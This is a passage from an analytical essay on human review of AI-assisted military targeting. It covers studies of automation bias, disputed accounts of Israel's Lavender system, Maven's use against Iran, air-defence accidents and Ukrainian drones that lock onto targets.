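The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare*, which came out in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed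 information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

These results count against the assumption that officers will automatically defer to software. But they don't show that officers catch the software's mistakes, because a lower approval rate can still be much too high. Suppose that half of 100 recommended strikes are unlawful, and that officers approve 80 of them when a human makes the recommendations and 70 when software does. The officers would be averse to the software but would still approve at least 20 unlawful strikes on its advice. Explanations could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. The participants also knew that no real strike would follow, which may have made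 them either more careful or less careful.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 81 Australian cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a weapon, or with only a camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. On-screen labels made to look like AI output were right, wrong or absent.

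The labels had no significant effect. The researchers blurred the clips for a second group of 27 cadets, which reduced the share of correct decisions from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. With so few cadets, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many of the cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

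Although the cadets ignored the labels, about 31 percent of their shots in the clear clips were at someone who held only a camera or a phone. The paper interprets these figures as a sign of hesitation to fire, but its statistical model suggests that most of the mistakes came from firing too readily. When a person in military clothing held an unusually shaped camera, the model puts the chance of a correct decision at 32 percent with a wrong label and only about 35 percent with a correct one, which means that cadets mostly shot even when the label was correct.

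### Disputed accounts from Gaza

The best-known account of target approval in wartime concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's investigation, which relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes its claim that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had chosen a person or to look at the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure it was a man.

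The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an anonymous source who told the news site Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. The table compares the two accounts.

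| Point | Anonymous sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Marks people as suspected militants | Helps analysts by bringing intelligence together |
| Check before a strike | Often about 20 seconds, mainly on the target's sex | Independent examination by an analyst, including of the law |
| Who approves | A person, as a formality | A person, after that examination |

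Both accounts have a human in the loop, so we can't use that phrase to decide between them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible, because the software could merely collect data, as the military says, and the real problem would still be whether anyone analyses the data before a strike. The army may also have ordered independent examinations that some officers didn't carry out.

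Kahn and colleagues doubt the sources more strongly. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own routine, so it is some evidence that such reviews took place but very weak evidence of how common they were.

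### What a 20-second review can catch

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation takes about 33 minutes to review 100. If 10 of the 100 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 3 of those and approves the rest, 7 of the 97 approved targets are wrong. The error rate falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent, and the 7 wrong targets are approved with a human formally in the loop. These error figures are invented, although +972's sources said a sample check had found Lavender to be about 90 percent accurate.

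The mistakes a reviewer catches depend on what they check. Someone who only confirms that the target is a man will notice a woman on the list, but won't notice that a man merely shares a militant's name or has bought a militant's old phone.

More thorough review depends partly on staffing. Lavender reportedly marked more than 37,000 people. Checking each for half an hour would take about 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. An army at war may not have 50 analysts to spare, but it could instead approve targets more slowly.

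Brief approval may be reasonable if it follows a careful process. If an analyst had already spent an hour on each of the 100 recommendations and removed 8 of the 10 wrong ones, a final reviewer who caught 30 percent of the remaining errors would let through one or two. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that nothing had changed since the analyst looked. The reviewer would be relying on the analyst, much as the F-16 pilot relies on a headquarters that has already validated the compound.

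Trained staff may also review better than the experiments with the public suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did work that suited their background. Some studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. A good interface could help by showing the reviewer the original images and any evidence against the identification, instead of a single score.

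Training officers to understand the software's faults doesn't remove their incentive to agree with it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that commanders who follow their own judgement and get it wrong may look negligent, whereas those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available.

Targeting without AI also produces errors. If analysts working alone misidentified 15 targets in 100, a process using AI that let through 7 errors in 100 would be an improvement. Nobody seems to have published comparable error rates for targeting with and without AI. A lower error rate can still mean more dead civilians if the number of attacks rises. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the force attacked them all, the human-led process would produce 15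 mistaken attacks a year at an error rate of 15 percent, and the AI system would produce almost 1,300 at a rate of 7 percent.

Shereshevsky's own concern is lawful attacks. The law permits armed forces to attack military targets but doesn't oblige them to attack every one, and in the past they often couldn't find enough targets to approach the legal limit. Software removes that restraint by making targets easier to find. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would not restore it, because each target, judged on its own, would deserve approval.

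### Maven in the Iran campaign

The U.S. military's Maven Smart System is a decision support system that combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, say that U.S. Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

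If software cuts the time needed to assemble a case from ten hours to ten minutes, a commander could spend some of the time saved studying it properly before deciding whether to approve it. The reports don't establish whether commanders did this. In 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven only found potential targets in Iraq and Syria and that people double-checked its suggestions. That statement covered about 85 air strikes, so it doesn't show that people could double-check thousands in the same way.

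The number of people involved may matter as much as the time available. Before the war with Iran, 20 staff in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the saved labour was presumably routine, such as copying coordinates between systems. But Ekelhof's argument that control is spread across many people is weaker when there are only 20, because fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake, such as a timber lorry identified as a launcher.

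Approval also can't correct an omission. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's choices before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. Suppose software sorts through 400 vehicles and presents 40, but leaves out the real launcher. The commander could examine all 40 carefully and never learn about the other 360. None of the experiments above tested this kind of error, since participants always had the aircraft, the strike or the gunman in front of them.

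Reports from Gaza and Iran can establish that an arrangement for human control existed and how some of its users experienced it. Measuring how often reviewers missed errors would require a count of all recommendations, right and wrong, including those the reviewers rejected. Seven wrongly approved targets, for example, could come from 100 reviews or 10,000. Journalists are more likely to hear about a disaster than about an officer who rejected a bad target, while armed forces prefer to publicise their successes.

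The reports also do not show what would have happened without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army fighting a deeply hated enemy in a city would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would attack as many targets as its human analysts could find.

### Supervision of air defences

Air-defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use, provide a much longer record of human supervision. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and studied failures in which four systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has turned crews from active controllers into passive supervisors, who have little to do most of the time and then must judge a complicated machine's output very quickly.

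In two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the planes as enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automatic settings. British investigators found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

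On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The ship could not launch a missile until the crew acted, so control was at least human-in-the-loop, which is stricter than the supervision that Bode and Watts mainly criticise.

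Bode and Watts also examine the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iranian investigators blamed the 2020 disaster on a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without approval from the command centre. Excessive trust in automation therefore explains some of these disasters much better than others.

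Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort. Operators need to understand how the system makes decisions and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. These conditions address both too much trust in the system and too little. A Patriot crew that knew its system sometimes confused aircraft with missiles would have had grounds to hesitate. A crew on the *Vincennes* that understood how Aegis had identified the airliner might have believed the system.

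Bode and Watts chose incidents in which supervision failed, so the incidents can't show how often it works. There is no list of the times a crew stopped a Patriot from firing at a friendly aircraft.

People may become worse at supervising a system as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more errors from automation bias when a system is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, suppose an improved system makes 2 mistakes instead of 10, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches 10 percent of them instead of 30. On average, 1.8 mistakes get through, compared with 7 before. The reviewer contributes far less, but the result is much safer. Whether an expert should welcome the change depends on which of Davidovic's purposes the reviewer is there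 to serve.

### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. In one common response, the pilot finds a target on the video and locks the software onto it, and the drone then steers itself over the last stretch to the target, even if the link fails.

Locking a drone onto a target divides the "engage" step in two. First, a human chooses the particular vehicle, a more specific choice than the operator of a radar-hunting munition makes. The drone then continues with full autonomy because nobody can call it back. If the lock holds, the drone is similar to a guided bomb after release. If smoke hides the chosen vehicle and the software locks onto a similar one behind it, the drone has in effect selected a new target.

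The longer the last stretch, the more the surroundings can change after the pilot chooses the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in 36 seconds, enough time for a bus to pull up beside the truck. Three miles, the distance that worried the Dutch policymaker in Schipper's interviews, would take almost three minutes. By then the pilot's judgement about the surroundings may be badly out of date, even though the pilot chose the target in the same way.

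Drones that search for and attack targets without a pilot choosing them are a further step. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that drones able to track and engage enemies without human interaction have played a key role in Ukraine's strategy. This doesn't make clear how often crews let the drones act on their own. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived, but the technology has developed quickly since.

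There appear to be no public figures on how often either kind of drone hits the wrong vehicle. The drone usually destroys its own camera on impact, and the pilot may have lost the picture well before that. Many of these attacks also take place near the front, where few civilians remain, so even an excellent record there would be weak evidence that a drone would hit the right truck near a town. A drone without such software is also dangerous when the link fails, because it still carries its explosive and may come down anywhere.
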